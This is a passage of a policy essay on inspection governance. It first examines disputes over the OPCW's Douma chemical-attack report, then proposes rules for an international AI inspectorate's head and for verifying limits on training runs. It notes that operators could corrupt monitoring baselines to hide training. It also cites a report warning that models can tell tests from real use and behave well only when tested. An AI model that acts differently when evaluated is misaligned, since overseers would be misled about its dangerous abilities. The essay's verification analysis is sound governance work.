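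Whelan (2026) also argues that samples from the site contained no more trichlorophenols, a group of chlorinated compounds, than one would expect in the natural environment, and that the final report left this out. The identification team went well beyond those readings by consulting a third laboratory, a forensic institute and an independent chemist, and by testing the staging theories against the chemical data. It still concluded that the building had contained very high concentrations of chlorine. Whelan's claim that the two omitted points would have reversed the final report's conclusions therefore looks too strong. He says his letters to the OPCW's head were about scientific bias in the investigation, not about whether a chemical attack had happened.

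### The witnesses

The mission interviewed twice as many people in another country as in Damascus, and the two groups disagreed. In October 2019, a panel that had heard Whelan's evidence complained in the Courage Foundation's *Analytical Points* that only testimony supporting a chemical attack had contributed to the conclusions. Another critique, *Briefing note on the final report of the OPCW Fact-Finding Mission*, objected that the final report merged all the testimony into one account without analysing the discrepancies.

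Some of the Damascus witnesses have since explained why they denied the attack. Two doctors and a nurse told Abou Rahal (2024), in *Syrian medics say were coerced into false chemical attack testimony*, that security officials had threatened them. One doctor said his questioner had left a gun on the table, pointing at him. When the OPCW interviewed the medics in a Damascus hotel, the authorities made them record the conversation with recorders or their phones. Later that month they flew to The Hague through Moscow to repeat their denials.

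Hassan Diab, an 11-year-old boy who appeared in the hospital video, also went to The Hague. Mackey (2018) had already reported in *Russian TV Interview With Syrian Boy Was Secretly Conducted at Army Facility* that a Russian war correspondent concealed where he had interviewed the boy. Lucas (2026) introduces in *Now and Then* an Observer interview with Diab, now 19, about how he was forced to lie.

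These witnesses now live under a government that overthrew Assad, so investigators should check their new accounts too. But the three medics' accounts agree, and the identification team had already reported reliable indications of threats against medical staff in 2023. The mission was therefore right not to give the Damascus interviews equal weight. It could still have described how the two groups' accounts conflicted and explained how it resolved the conflict.

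### Pressure, exclusion and the 2020 inquiry

In November 2019 the journalist Jonathan Steele reported one of the dissenters' most serious claims. On 4 July 2018, two days before the interim report came out, an OPCW manager reportedly called members of the drafting team to his office, where three American officials told them that Syria had carried out a gas attack. The United States was entitled to give the OPCW information, but it had just bombed Syria over this attack, and privately briefing the people writing the report would look like pressure even if it changed nothing. The interim report did not adopt the American conclusion. The claim rests on the dissenters' word, and the OPCW's 2020 report on the leaks does not mention it.

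The dissenters also say that managers excluded the inspectors who had gone to Syria. Henderson told a meeting of Security Council members in January 2020 that by the time of the interim report, the team had "serious misgivings that a chemical attack had occurred", according to a summary in United Nations (2020). The Courage Foundation's panel found that many of these inspectors had no part in the final report and did not know its contents until it was published. An unnamed former senior official supported the complaint of suppression in an email and attributed their own silence to outside pressure, according to the Ron Paul Institute's *New leaks shatter OPCW's attacks on Douma whistleblowers*. An anonymous email in a partisan article is weak evidence, but the OPCW has answered the complaint mainly by describing the limited roles of Henderson and Whelan, which does little to address whether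 the other inspectors were excluded.

After the engineering assessment appeared online, Fernando Arias, the OPCW's head, ordered an inquiry. His deputy, Odette Melono, led it with two outside investigators (Melono, 2020, *Opening Remarks by the OPCW Deputy Director-General*). They interviewed 29 people and found serious breaches of confidentiality. Henderson had engaged university professors against instructions, misled them about his authority, and given them a USB drive containing highly protected material. Whelan had kept discussing confidential evidence with staff after he left. Both men refused to cooperate, Whelan by setting conditions, and the investigators could not establish who had leaked the assessment.

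The rules the two men broke mattered because exposure could endanger witnesses in Syria. But the inquiry examined how the men had handled information, not whether the final report had omitted evidence. Even so, when Arias presented its results to member states, he called the men's conclusions "erroneous, uninformed, and wrong". The inquiry was also run by the deputy of the man Whelan had complained to.

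Before the leak, Whelan had tried to raise his concerns internally, writing to Arias in March and April 2019. Arias replied in June, reminding Whelan of his duty of secrecy but, by Whelan's account, not addressing the toxicology. In August Whelan asked the two colleagues who had been to Germany with him to take up the matter. They forwarded his email to Arias's chief of cabinet, who answered, "DG's instructions are to not engage with this person." Whelan learned of this reply only because the OPCW later submitted it to the ILO Tribunal. He adds that the chief of cabinet had represented France at the OPCW when France bombed Syria over Douma, and so would have had a conflict of interest in screening the complaint.

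In late 2025 the Tribunal set aside the OPCW's decisions to censure Whelan and bar him from working there again. It found that the OPCW had not properly informed him of the charges, and awarded him €20,000 in moral damages and €2,000 in costs, according to Kevork Almassian, a commentator who sympathises with him. Whelan had asked for €350,000. The judges did not rule on what had happened in Douma, though some of his supporters called the judgment a vindication. The judgment shows that the OPCW disciplined a dissenter unfairly. The omission of the toxicologists' opinion and the refusal to discuss it are separate complaints, and the OPCW's own documents support both.

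### The vote on Bustani

José Bustani, whom the OPCW's members had dismissed in 2002, sat on the panel that heard Whelan's evidence. Russia held the Security Council's presidency in October 2020 and invited him to speak at a meeting on Syria's chemical weapons. Britain objected on behalf of several members. According to the UN summary of the meeting, its representative argued that Bustani had "stepped down" in 2002 and was not relevant to the discussion. That wording left out his dismissal, which the ILO Tribunal had ruled unlawful.

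| Vote on hearing Bustani, 5 October 2020 | Members |
|---|---|
| For: 3 | China, Russia, South Africa |
| Against: 6 | Belgium, Estonia, France, Germany, United Kingdom, United States |
| Abstaining: 6 | The remaining members |

Procedural motions in the Council need nine votes and no member can veto them, so the wording of the question mattered. If the Council had voted on the objection instead, six votes would not have been enough to keep Bustani out. Security Council Report's *November 2020 Monthly Forecast* (2020) uses this meeting as an example of members disagreeing about what they were voting on.

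Britain had a point about relevance, because Bustani had left the OPCW 16 years before the attack and knew the evidence mainly through the dissenters. But the Council regularly listens to speakers with less experience of chemical inspections, and three of the states voting against him had bombed Syria in response to the attack. Refusing to hear him achieved little, because Russia's ambassador read out his statement. It kept other members from questioning Bustani about what he did not know, and gave Russia another example of Western governments silencing a critic.

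### How to record dissent

The OPCW could have avoided much of this dispute by adding a few paragraphs to the final report saying that toxicologists had doubted chlorine as the cause of death and that an inspector thought someone had placed the cylinders by hand, and explaining why the mission gave more weight to other evidence. American intelligence agencies did something similar in their October 2002 estimate on Iraq, which included the disagreement of the State Department's intelligence bureau about the aluminium tubes. The dissent did not change the majority's conclusion, but later investigators could see that the bureau had judged the evidence correctly.

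Before publishing a report, an inspectorate could routinely allow any inspector who had worked on the case to file a signed statement identifying the conclusion they disputed, the evidence for their objection, and any evidence they had not seen. The team leader would have to reply in writing, and the inspectorate would send both texts to all member states with the report. Under this procedure, Henderson's assessment would have appeared alongside the outside experts' studies, with a note that he had not read those studies.

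A manager could still suppress a dissent by ruling that its author was not on the team, so the right to file one should depend on having handled the evidence rather than on formal membership. Inspectors whose contracts expire before the final report, as Whelan's did, should still be able to dissent about the evidence they saw. Managers could also use confidentiality as an excuse to suppress a dissent, so someone other than those being criticized should decide what to remove to protect witnesses, perhaps a small panel of scientists whom neither the head nor any single state can appoint or dismiss. An inspectorate with such a procedure would also have a stronger case for punishing leaks.

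Releasing the dissent and the reply to all members at once would make them less useful to a hostile state. An accused state, for example, would find it harder to present the dissent as a secret if every government had already read it alongside a reply. Al-Bab notes that in April 2019, more than two weeks before Henderson's assessment appeared online, Russia sent the OPCW a letter that made remarkably similar points about the cylinders. Russia may have already seen the assessment, though the similarity does not prove it. Syria sent the OPCW a list of questions about the 2020 inquiry and asked it to publish the answers (Syrian Mission to the OPCW, 2020).

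Under this procedure, a government could press its nationals on the staff to file objections, and an accused state would quote any dissent and ignore the reply. Requiring specific evidence would discourage empty objections but would not stop selective quotation. Keeping dissent private doesn't stop selective quotation either, and Syria and Russia were already calling the Douma attack staged in April 2018, before either inspector had objected to a report. A published dissent would be most useful to undecided governments, because they could compare the objection with the reply before deciding how to vote.

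## Choosing and protecting the head of an AI inspectorate

Iraq could keep Ekéus out of UNMOVIC only because three permanent members of the Security Council objected to him, and Syria relied on Russia's veto to end the Joint Investigative Mechanism. The members that an AI inspectorate would inspect most would not need other states to protect them. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) describes the United States and China as the centres of most frontier AI development, and both would expect a large say in choosing the head. The closest precedent is the OPCW in its early years, when the United States and Russia had the largest declared stockpiles of chemical weapons, and the United States led the removal of the organisation's first head in 2002.

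### Where the talks stand

The United States and China have begun to discuss AI risks but have not agreed to any inspections. During Xi Jinping's state visit to the United States in September 2026, they agreed to hold a dialogue on AI, with a round planned for November, and to set up a channel for communicating about incidents, according to Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026). The White House called the dialogue the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", as Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, said in November that the two countries would share methods of testing models and alert each other directly to serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Governments can share methods and send alerts without an international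 secretariat or a head to lead it.

When Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, Trump rejected global regulation of AI and warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi called for AI to stay under human control (Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026). Bessent said the next day that the two presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Ng (2026) reported in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that they did not settle their disputes over AI chips and export controls.

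In September, leaders and ministers from 21 countries, together with the European Commission, asked UN members to consider a new body that would set standards for frontier AI, verify compliance and convene states when AI capabilities cross agreed thresholds. The signatories included Germany, Canada, Australia and Singapore, but not the United States or China (Stanciuc, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, 2026). Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, has said he wants to broker a global agreement during his country's coming presidency of the G20. In October, about 400 researchers called for an international body to enforce safety standards (Reuters, *Around 400 researchers call for international body to enforce safety standards*, 2026).

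However, G20 ministers have backed an American push against new AI regulators, and China signed their declaration. TechRepublic's *G20 Backs U.S. Push to Avoid New AI Regulators* attributes the two countries' agreement to a shared interest in weak outside limits, which help them keep dominating the market. If that is right, the two governments may agree more readily on keeping an inspectorate weak than on who should lead it.

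An audit will convince few governments if the auditor depends on one of the states under inspection. That dependence may be a bigger obstacle to AI inspection than technical difficulty. Martin and Kelly (2026) argue in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* that governments can limit the development and use of frontier AI in ways that outsiders can verify and audit.

### What the published designs propose

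In 1946, before the IAEA existed, the United States proposed an international atomic authority with inspection powers and insisted that no permanent member of the Security Council could use its veto to escape punishment for violations. The Soviet Union refused, and the authority was never created. In a short 2023 blog post, OpenAI's leaders suggested that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, would eventually need something like the IAEA. The post did not discuss how to choose the agency's head.

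The 2025 draft by Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute is much more detailed. It would ban training AI models with more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, about a quarter of the number used to train the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1. A Coalition Technical Body, led by a Director-General, would coordinate verification. The Executive Council above it would at first have only two members, the United States and China. Other countries could join the agreement, and they could also join the council if the negotiators allowed it.

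The Director-General would serve a four-year term, renewable once, as at the OPCW. The council could recall the Director-General, but presumably only by consensus, which Scher and colleagues require for all the council's "proactive" decisions.

| Decision in the draft | Who must agree | What one power could do alone |
|---|---|---|
| Appointing or reappointing the head | Both powers | Block it |
| Recalling the head | Both powers | Block it |
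| Adopting the budget, which council members fund | Both powers | Block it |
| Ordinary decisions of the technical body | Neither, unless one objects | Veto them |
| Urgent changes to limits, made by the head | Neither for 30 days, then both | End them after 30 days |

Neither power could dismiss the head by itself, which would protect the head from what happened to Bustani, whom the United States had dismissed over China's objection. But either could refuse the head a second term, so a head who wanted one would have reason to avoid offending either power. The draft's article on the council and the head does not specify grounds for recall or provide for a hearing. If inspectors found that both powers were cheating, the two could agree to recall the head for reporting it.

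That article also doesn't provide for a vacancy. If the powers could not agree on a successor, nobody could make the urgent changes that the draft reserves for the head. A power that wanted fewer restrictions could therefore benefit from an empty post.

The council would also approve challenge inspections, which a member requests when it suspects another of cheating. If the consensus rule applies, the accused power could block an inspection of itself. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a challenge inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of its council votes to stop it.

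Scher and colleagues defend the two-member council as a reflection of "underlying geopolitical realities", and they offer the text as an illustration for negotiators to change. They also expect the two powers to check on each other with their own satellites, intelligence agencies and inspectors, so that neither has to rely on the Director-General's word. This is a sensible precaution for the United States and China, but it does less for the other members. Those members most need an independent head, because they would have to accept the same limits and mostly lack the means to check whether the two powers were keeping to them.

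### A single longer term

Unlike ElBaradei in 2004, a head limited to a single term of six or seven years would not need votes for another. The International Criminal Court already limits its prosecutor to one term of up to nine years.

The members would have to live with a bad choice for longer, and each appointment would matter more, so the two AI powers would probably fight harder over it. AI also changes much faster than nuclear physics. A head chosen for technical knowledge might be badly out of date by the sixth year, which is a reason to prefer someone who has run inspections and to leave the technical work to deputies on shorter contracts.

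### A shortlist from an expert panel

An expert panel could make it harder for powerful states to rule out candidates in private, as they did before Blix's appointment to UNMOVIC. The panel would interview candidates and publish a shortlist of three, with reasons, and the council would have to choose one of them. A powerful state could still argue against a candidate, but it could not keep rejecting names until someone cautious was proposed.

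The two powers would then try to influence the panel. A cap on members from any one country would help, and the UN's scientific panel on AI already allows no more than two members per nationality. Getting governments to respect the panel's shortlist is harder. In 2020 a committee advised by experts gave the International Criminal Court's member states a shortlist of four candidates for prosecutor. The states widened the list and elected Karim Khan, who was not on the original one. An inspectorate's treaty would therefore have to make the shortlist binding, but governments may not want to give that much power to people they cannot instruct.

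### Excluding nationals of the AI powers

China would have little reason to believe an American head who cleared an American company, and the United States would have the same doubt about a Chinese head who cleared a Chinese one. By custom, the IAEA and the OPCW have nearly always chosen heads who are not citizens of the great powers. A written rule to the same effect would stop the United States and China from agreeing to take turns in the post, an arrangement that would give each a friendly head half the time.

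The rule would exclude many of the people who know frontier AI best. Citizenship is also a poor guide to loyalty, since a Canadian or a Singaporean may have spent a whole career at an American developer and still own its shares. A ban on recent employment at developers and financial interests in them would exclude such candidates, but it would shrink the field further. That is probably acceptable for the head, who mainly directs inspectors and deals with governments, but extending the ban to the technical staff would be a mistake.

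### Co-heads or paired deputies

If the inspectorate had two heads, one from each power, neither country would have to trust a single head from the other. But each head could block the other, which was the main objection to Khrushchev's plan for three heads at the UN. For example, a finding against China would need the signature of someone China had chosen.

The draft by Scher and colleagues gives each country a similar veto at a lower level. Training runs of between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations need written approval from both American and Chinese inspectors, who must be physically present. This is less harmful than having two heads, because a deadlock stops one training run rather than the whole inspectorate. A refusal also errs on the side of caution, whereas a suspected violation may continue while two heads disagree over a finding.

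Paired deputies are a better compromise. An American and a Chinese deputy could see all the evidence and advise the head, who would not need their consent. Each power would know that nobody had hidden anything from its deputy. But secrets would be harder to keep, since a deputy might warn a government about a coming inspection or pass on what inspectors had learned about a rival's models. The head could reduce the first risk by telling both deputies about an unannounced inspection only when it begins.

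### Removal for cause before a tribunal

The ILO Tribunal's ruling for Bustani came more than a year after he had lost his job. An AI inspectorate could instead require a hearing before any vote to dismiss its head. When the members set up the inspectorate, they would approve a list of experienced judges from many countries. If enough governments accused the head, three judges drawn by lot from the list would hear the case within a fixed period, perhaps 90 days. The members could vote on dismissal only if the judges upheld at least one charge.

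The treaty would have to define the charges that justify removing a head. Grave misconduct and incapacity are the easy ones, but members would also need a way to remove a head who is honest but incompetent, for example one who repeatedly ignores auditors' warnings or fails to carry out required inspections. The treaty should also state that a head can never be dismissed for the content of a finding. In 2002 such a procedure would have forced the United States to prove its complaints about Bustani's management to people who did not depend on American dues.

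An accused head would stay in office for up to three months unless the judges ordered a suspension, and governments might hesitate to share secrets with the inspectorate during that time. The judges would also have to decide whether a charge of mismanagement was sincere. A case would weaken the head even if it failed, so a powerful state might file charges before an important report just to cast doubt on it.

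### Limits on later posts

A head of the IAEA may hope for a later job at the UN. The head of an AI inspectorate might also hope for one at an AI company, which could pay far more. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, the Director-General could judge activities such as medical technology and self-driving vehicles safe enough to exempt from the limits on training, subject to the council's veto. The prospect of working for a company that wanted an exemption could influence that judgment, even if the company never mentioned a job.

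Banning former heads from working for governments, AI developers and their large investors for perhaps three years would weaken this incentive. The inspectorate could enforce the ban by paying former heads their salary monthly for as long as they complied. This would cost very little compared with the inspectorate's budget, but the payments would not deter a former head if a developer offered many times that salary. Some good candidates would also refuse the job because of the ban. The ban would need to cover the senior deputies too, since they would do much of the work on exemptions.

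### Advance funding

The American threat to stop paying the OPCW worked partly because the organisation had no financial reserve. If members of an AI inspectorate had to build one up before inspections began, the inspectorate could keep working for a while after a major power stopped paying. How long the reserve would last depends on how members share the costs. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, only members of the Executive Council would fund the regular budget. If the United States and China each paid half and one of them stopped, a reserve of one year's budget would cover the gap for two years. If that power's share were 22%, as the United States' is at the OPCW, the same reserve would last more than four years.

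The simplest protection is to have more countries fund the inspectorate. A reserve adds protection but ties up public money and gives members less control over a wasteful head. The US Congress usually approves spending one year at a time and may refuse to pay into a reserve for later years. The inspectorate would also have to keep the reserve where neither power could freeze it, because American sanctions can reach accounts well outside the United States.

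### A worked example with 41 votes

Suppose an AI inspectorate has a 41-member council, like the OPCW's, which appoints and removes the head by a two-thirds vote of all its members. Each decision then needs 28 votes, so 14 members can block it.

The 14 votes that protect a head from dismissal can therefore also block a successor. A power with 13 reliable allies could keep a friendly head in office until the end of the term, then block every other candidate.

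To see the effect of different rules, suppose that one AI power can count on 15 votes, including its own, the other on 12, and the remaining 14 members are uncommitted.

| Decision | Votes needed | Votes that block | Uncommitted votes the group of 15 needs | Uncommitted votes the group of 12 needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removal | 28 | 14 | 13 | More than there are |
| Removal, higher bar | 31 | 11 | More than there are | More than there are |
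| Appointment, first stage | 28 | 14 | 13 | More than there are |
| Appointment, second stage | 25 | 17 | 10 | 13 |
| Appointment, third stage | 21 | 21 | 6 | 9 |

If dismissal required 28 votes, the larger group could remove the head by winning over 13 of the 14 uncommitted members. That is a lot, but the United States won over more governments than that in 2002. If dismissal required 31 votes, or three-quarters of the council, the larger group would need at least two votes from the rival group even if it won over every uncommitted member, because together they have only 29.

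The drawback of the higher bar is that 11 votes could save a head who had taken bribes. The treaty could deal with this by linking the bar to the judges' ruling. Dismissal would take 21 votes if the judges found grave misconduct, but still 31 if they found incompetence, which is easier to allege for political reasons.

The threshold for appointing a head could start at 28 votes and fall to 25 if nobody had won after a month. At 28, the group of 15 could block every candidate, and so could the group of 12 with two more votes. At 25, blocking takes 17 votes, more than either group has. A candidate whom the larger group opposed could then win with the votes of the smaller group and 13 of the uncommitted members.

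Lowering the threshold again, to 21 votes, would make deadlock very unlikely, but the larger group could then reject every compromise, knowing that it would soon need only six more votes. The new head might take office against the wishes of 20 members, including one of the AI powers, and the higher threshold for removal would protect that head for the whole term. Stopping at 25 seems safer. If members wanted a third stage anyway, they could limit a head who won fewer than 25 votes to a two-year term.

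A caretaker rule decides who runs the inspectorate while the voting continues. Without one, a power that dislikes inspections gains from every week of delay. If the outgoing head stays on, 14 supporters can prolong the term by blocking a successor for as long as election requires 28 votes. If a deputy from one of the AI powers takes over, that power also gains from delay.

The council could avoid all three problems by naming a caretaker when it appoints the head, years before anyone knows which findings will be in dispute. The caretaker would come from neither AI power, have the head's full authority for up to six months, and be unable to stand for the permanent post. A caretaker might still leave a difficult finding for the next head, so the treaty should keep report deadlines running during a vacancy.

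With all three changes, the group of 15 could not leave the post empty or dismiss the head with the help of the uncommitted members alone. It would still have a strong say in who got the job. But the example assumes that both powers accept a council in which other countries can outvote them, and neither has shown any sign of accepting one.

### Would the powers leave?

A powerful state may leave an inspectorate if it cannot influence the head. Scher and colleagues accept that states with great economic and military resources will join only if an agreement suits their security and economic interests. If the United States left, the inspectorate would lose access to many of the most advanced developers, and China would have little reason to stay. On this view, a cautious head who keeps both powers in the agreement is better than a fearless one who drives them out. The Soviet rejection of the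 1946 plan supports this argument, since the plan would have taken away the great powers' veto and no inspectorate was created.

The main reply is that each power needs to be able to trust what the inspectorate reports about the other. Scher and colleagues expect each to assume that its rival is hiding chips. A report that clears China will not reassure Washington if Beijing could have dismissed the head who wrote it, and the reverse is also true. Each power therefore has a reason to give up its influence over the head if the other does the same.

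States have also stayed in inspectorates after losing fights over them. The United States remained in the IAEA after it failed to stop ElBaradei's third term. Russia remained in the OPCW after members overrode its objections and let inspectors assign blame for chemical attacks in Syria, and after it lost its council seat.

But those precedents are weaker than they look. ElBaradei's disputed findings were about Iraq and Iran, and the OPCW's were about Syria. The IAEA inspects the five recognised nuclear powers only at sites they volunteer. A finding by an AI inspectorate could stop a leading American or Chinese company from training its next model, which would hurt its home country much more directly. The United States is also clearly willing to leave an international body it dislikes. It left the World Health Organization in January 2026, despite having been one of its largest funders.

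The reply also depends on how much each power needs reassurance. A government with good intelligence about its rival needs an inspectorate less, and a government that believes it is about to win the race may not want an inspectorate at all. The draft would deny countries outside the agreement any AI chips that could lead to superintelligence if used without supervision. This might keep most countries in the agreement, but it would have much less effect on the United States, whose companies design most of the leading chips, or on China, which makes its own.

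A powerful state can gain leverage from the possibility that it will leave, even if it stays. In 2002 the threat to stop paying was enough to persuade some governments that Bustani should go. A long notice period would weaken a threat to leave. Members can quit the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty on three months' notice, but an AI treaty could require a year, with inspections and payments continuing throughout. A determined government could ignore the rule, but expelling inspectors early would warn its rival that something was wrong.

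The powers might accept an independent head more easily if they had enough control over other things. The treaty could guarantee them council seats, protect their companies' secrets and define narrowly what inspectors may examine. A power that has helped set those limits has less to fear from the person who applies them. Introducing the treaty's measures in stages may also help. Scher and colleagues suggest beginning with transparency and confidence-building measures, and adding restrictions later. Rules on the head's tenure would be easiest to agree on at that early stage, before either power knows which of them will first want to remove a head.

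If the two powers still refused, they could inspect each other directly. The United States and the Soviet Union did this under their 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, which had no international secretariat and therefore no head for either side to pressure. This arrangement might satisfy the United States and China, but every other country would have to rely on what the two reported.

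## Protecting the findings of an AI inspectorate

Even when the head of an inspectorate is secure in the post, others can interfere with the evidence for a finding before it reaches the head, or with the text of the finding afterwards. Suppose the United States and China have accepted inspections and a limit of 10²⁴ operations on any training run, as in the 2025 draft by Scher and colleagues. Power-meter readings at a large data centre in one of the two countries then suggest an undeclared run. The inspectorate must use this evidence to produce a report that other governments will believe, even though the chips, the staff and most of the records are in the accused state.

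### What inspectors could measure

According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), inspectors would look for large training runs because people understand the dangers of AI too poorly to write the ideal rule, a direct ban on dangerous AI. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp et al., 2025) divides this job into checking that declared computing is what the operator says it is and checking that there is no undeclared computing. It lists six sources of evidence: security features in the chips, taps on the network between chips, external sensors such as power meters, whistleblowers, staff interviews and national intelligence. The last three could start with little preparation, but states could probably get round the first three until researchers had made much more progress.

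Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, recorded the current drawn by an Nvidia chip. He fitted a statistical model only to recordings of permitted work, such as answering users' requests, and used it to flag anything that looked different. It flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second windows that contained hidden training, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. But he tested only one chip running a small AI model, and a large data centre has many thousands of chips.

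Few governments would let inspectors put a sensor on every chip, so Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, studied whether a single power meter for the whole building could detect training. During training, chips alternate about once a second between computing and exchanging results, so their power use rises and falls rhythmically. The detector found at least 96% of undisguised runs, with false alarms in 1% of five-minute observations. Disguising a run made training less efficient, and a full day of monitoring still caught at least 87% of runs that used the best disguise tested.

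These results come from simulated data. The meter also detects the rhythm, so repetitive work other than training can set it off. For the day-long test, Kimpson and his co-authors set the false-alarm rate at 0.1%. At that rate, an inspectorate that checked 100 data centres every day would expect about 37 false alarms a year even if every operator obeyed the rules. Inspectors should therefore respond to an alarm by opening an inquiry, not by reporting a violation.

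Other methods could help with the inquiry. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026) uses readings from the chips' own software and covers 152 workloads, including 59 disguised training jobs. Collecting these readings takes few resources, but the operator controls the chips that produce them. *Training Witnesses* (2026) describes how to check a random sample of a training run's steps, because full cryptographic proofs still require a lot of computation. The operator has to keep compact records during training, so the method is better at confirming a declared run than at exposing a hidden one.

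### Why AI findings are easier to contest

In the Khan Shaykhun case, impurities linked the sarin to Syria's stockpile. A training run leaves no comparable evidence outside the operator's computers. Power records show that the chips were running, but inspectors have to estimate how many operations they performed.

Suppose that 1,000 chips ran for 28 days, each with a top speed of 10¹⁵ operations a second. Chips spend part of their time waiting for data, so the estimate depends on what share of their top speed inspectors assume:

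| Assumed share of top speed | Estimated operations | Compared with the limit of 10²⁴ |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 7.3 × 10²³ | Below |
| 40% | 9.7 × 10²³ | Just below |
| 45% | 1.1 × 10²⁴ | Above |

The operator's logs could settle the matter, but the operator may call them trade secrets. It could say the same about the model's weights, the numbers a model learns in training, which a rival would most like to steal.

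An agreement might also limit what a model can do, such as its ability to help someone build a biological weapon. The inspectors' finding would then depend on how they tested the model. The second International AI Safety Report, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), warns that models have become more likely to distinguish tests from real use, so dangerous abilities could go undetected. A company whose model failed could blame the method, and a rival government could say that a model that passed had behaved well only because it recognised the test.

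Evidence of secret data centres would often come from national intelligence, probably from the accused state's main rival. Baker and colleagues describe such intelligence as harder for third parties to verify. Inspectors could use it to decide where to look but should report only what they had examined themselves, as Blix did in Iraq.

Thresholds also go out of date quickly. Bengio and colleagues report that improvements increasingly come from techniques applied after a model's initial training, which a limit on initial training would miss. Tests have the same problem. OpenAI announced results for a new model, o3, after the first edition of the *International AI Safety Report* was written but before it was published. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025) had to add a note saying that AI had gained capabilities since the writing ended. An accused state could therefore admit that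 it had broken a limit but call the limit obsolete. The inspectorate should apply the limit in force when the training run began, and leave complaints about that limit to the member states.

AI evidence has one advantage over chemical samples. Laboratories have to divide a chemical sample and use some of it up, but any number of them can analyse identical copies of a digital recording. If the original recording is faulty, though, every copy will have the same fault.

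### From the alarm to the decision

The finding would pass through six steps, and different people could interfere at each:

| Step | Who could interfere | Main safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Collection | The operator or the host state | Jointly vetted devices, control tests |
| Analysis | Managers, or a laboratory under pressure from its government | Methods fixed in advance, laboratories in several countries |
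| Drafting | The head or senior managers | Signed technical annexes, recorded dissent |
| Review | The accused state | A short deadline, and a right to comment but not to edit |
| Release | The head or the council | A publication date set by the treaty |
| Decision | Council members | Facts kept separate from the judgement of a breach |

Both AI powers would examine the sensors before installation, so that neither could later claim its rival had rigged them. Inspectors would digitally sign each recording as they made it and store copies in several countries, so that later changes could be detected.

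Signatures do not help if the recording was misleading from the start. Kimpson's method compares a chip's activity with a reference recording of permitted work, made on the operator's own hardware. If inspectors accidentally leave out a kind of permitted work, constant false alarms alert them to the mistake. But if the operator corrupts the reference, the monitor can miss hidden training without raising any false alarms. Inspectors can test for this by running a training job and checking whether the monitor flags it. In Kimpson's experiments, this test exposed one kind of silent failure but not another, so inspectors would also need to supervise the reference recording closely.

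The table of estimates shows that anyone who chooses the assumed chip speed after seeing the data can determine the verdict. The inspectorate should therefore settle its assumptions, error margins and acceptable rate of false alarms before it collects evidence. Analysts could still correct a method that turns out to be wrong, but they would have to publish both the original and corrected results and explain the change.

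At least three laboratories in different countries would then analyse the recordings without seeing one another's results. Enough suitable laboratories may be hard to find. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), a UN advisory body, reports that most countries lack the expertise to assess the most capable models, and that institutions for independent assessment "remain embryonic". At first the inspectorate might have to use one American and one Chinese laboratory alongside two from elsewhere. That would be acceptable if it published each laboratory's result rather than an average.

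The inspectorate's analysts would sign a technical annex containing their estimate and its margin of error. The head of the inspectorate could write a summary but not change the annex. Inspectors who disagreed with the findings would have the right to file a dissent. A similar right at the OPCW might have prevented much of the dispute over its Douma investigation.

The accused state needs a chance to correct errors and identify secrets before a report is published, and two weeks might be enough. It could attach a reply of any reasonable length, but the analysts would decide whether to change their text. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) offers a useful precedent. It suggests that the UN panel publish preliminary versions of some reports as soon as the scientists in a working group have approved them. A separate advisory council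 could review the panel's annual report and add footnotes. Governments with similar rights at an inspectorate could object publicly but could not remove any of the text.

The treaty could require the inspectorate to publish its report 60 days after the laboratories received the recordings, whether or not the accused state had cooperated. A head hoping for another job could then neither delay a report nor rush it out. A fixed date would also protect an honest head from accusations about timing, such as those Grossi faced over his report on Iran in 2025. But a report might come due during a military crisis or before inspectors had finished. If the inquiry was unfinished, the inspectorate could say in the report what was missing and who had withheld it. In a crisis, the treaty could let the council delay publication once, by two weeks, if three-quarters of its members voted for the delay in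 public.

The annex would state how many operations the chips probably performed, and the council would decide whether that was a breach and what to do about it. An accused state might argue, for example, that the run produced a harmless medical model. This could be a fair argument because, as Baker and colleagues point out, verifying compliance with a technical rule does not establish that the rule serves its purpose. But it is an argument for leniency, and the council should not be able to change the estimate to reach the outcome it prefers.

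The treaty also has to specify what happens when the range of an estimate includes the limit. Governments interpreted the weapons that Blix reported as "unaccounted for" in Iraq however they liked. An AI treaty could require the operator to show inspectors its logs when an estimate is uncertain, without treating the uncertainty itself as a breach. Refusing would be a breach, which the council could establish without resolving the technical dispute.

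None of this would force the council to act. If the accused state had a veto there, it could block any penalty, but the other members would still have the report.

### How governments have treated AI assessments so far

No AI inspectorate exists in which to test these safeguards, but governments have already reacted to two international assessments, the International AI Safety Report and the work of the UN panel. The two are not entirely separate, because Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, chairs the report and co-chairs the panel.

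| Event | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| First Safety Report, January 2025 | Nominated an adviser | Nominated an adviser |
| UN resolution creating the panel, August 2025 | Let it pass without a vote | Let it pass without a vote |
| Second Safety Report, February 2026 | Declined to back it | Nominated an adviser |
| Appointment of the UN panel's members, February 2026 | Voted against | Voted in favour |

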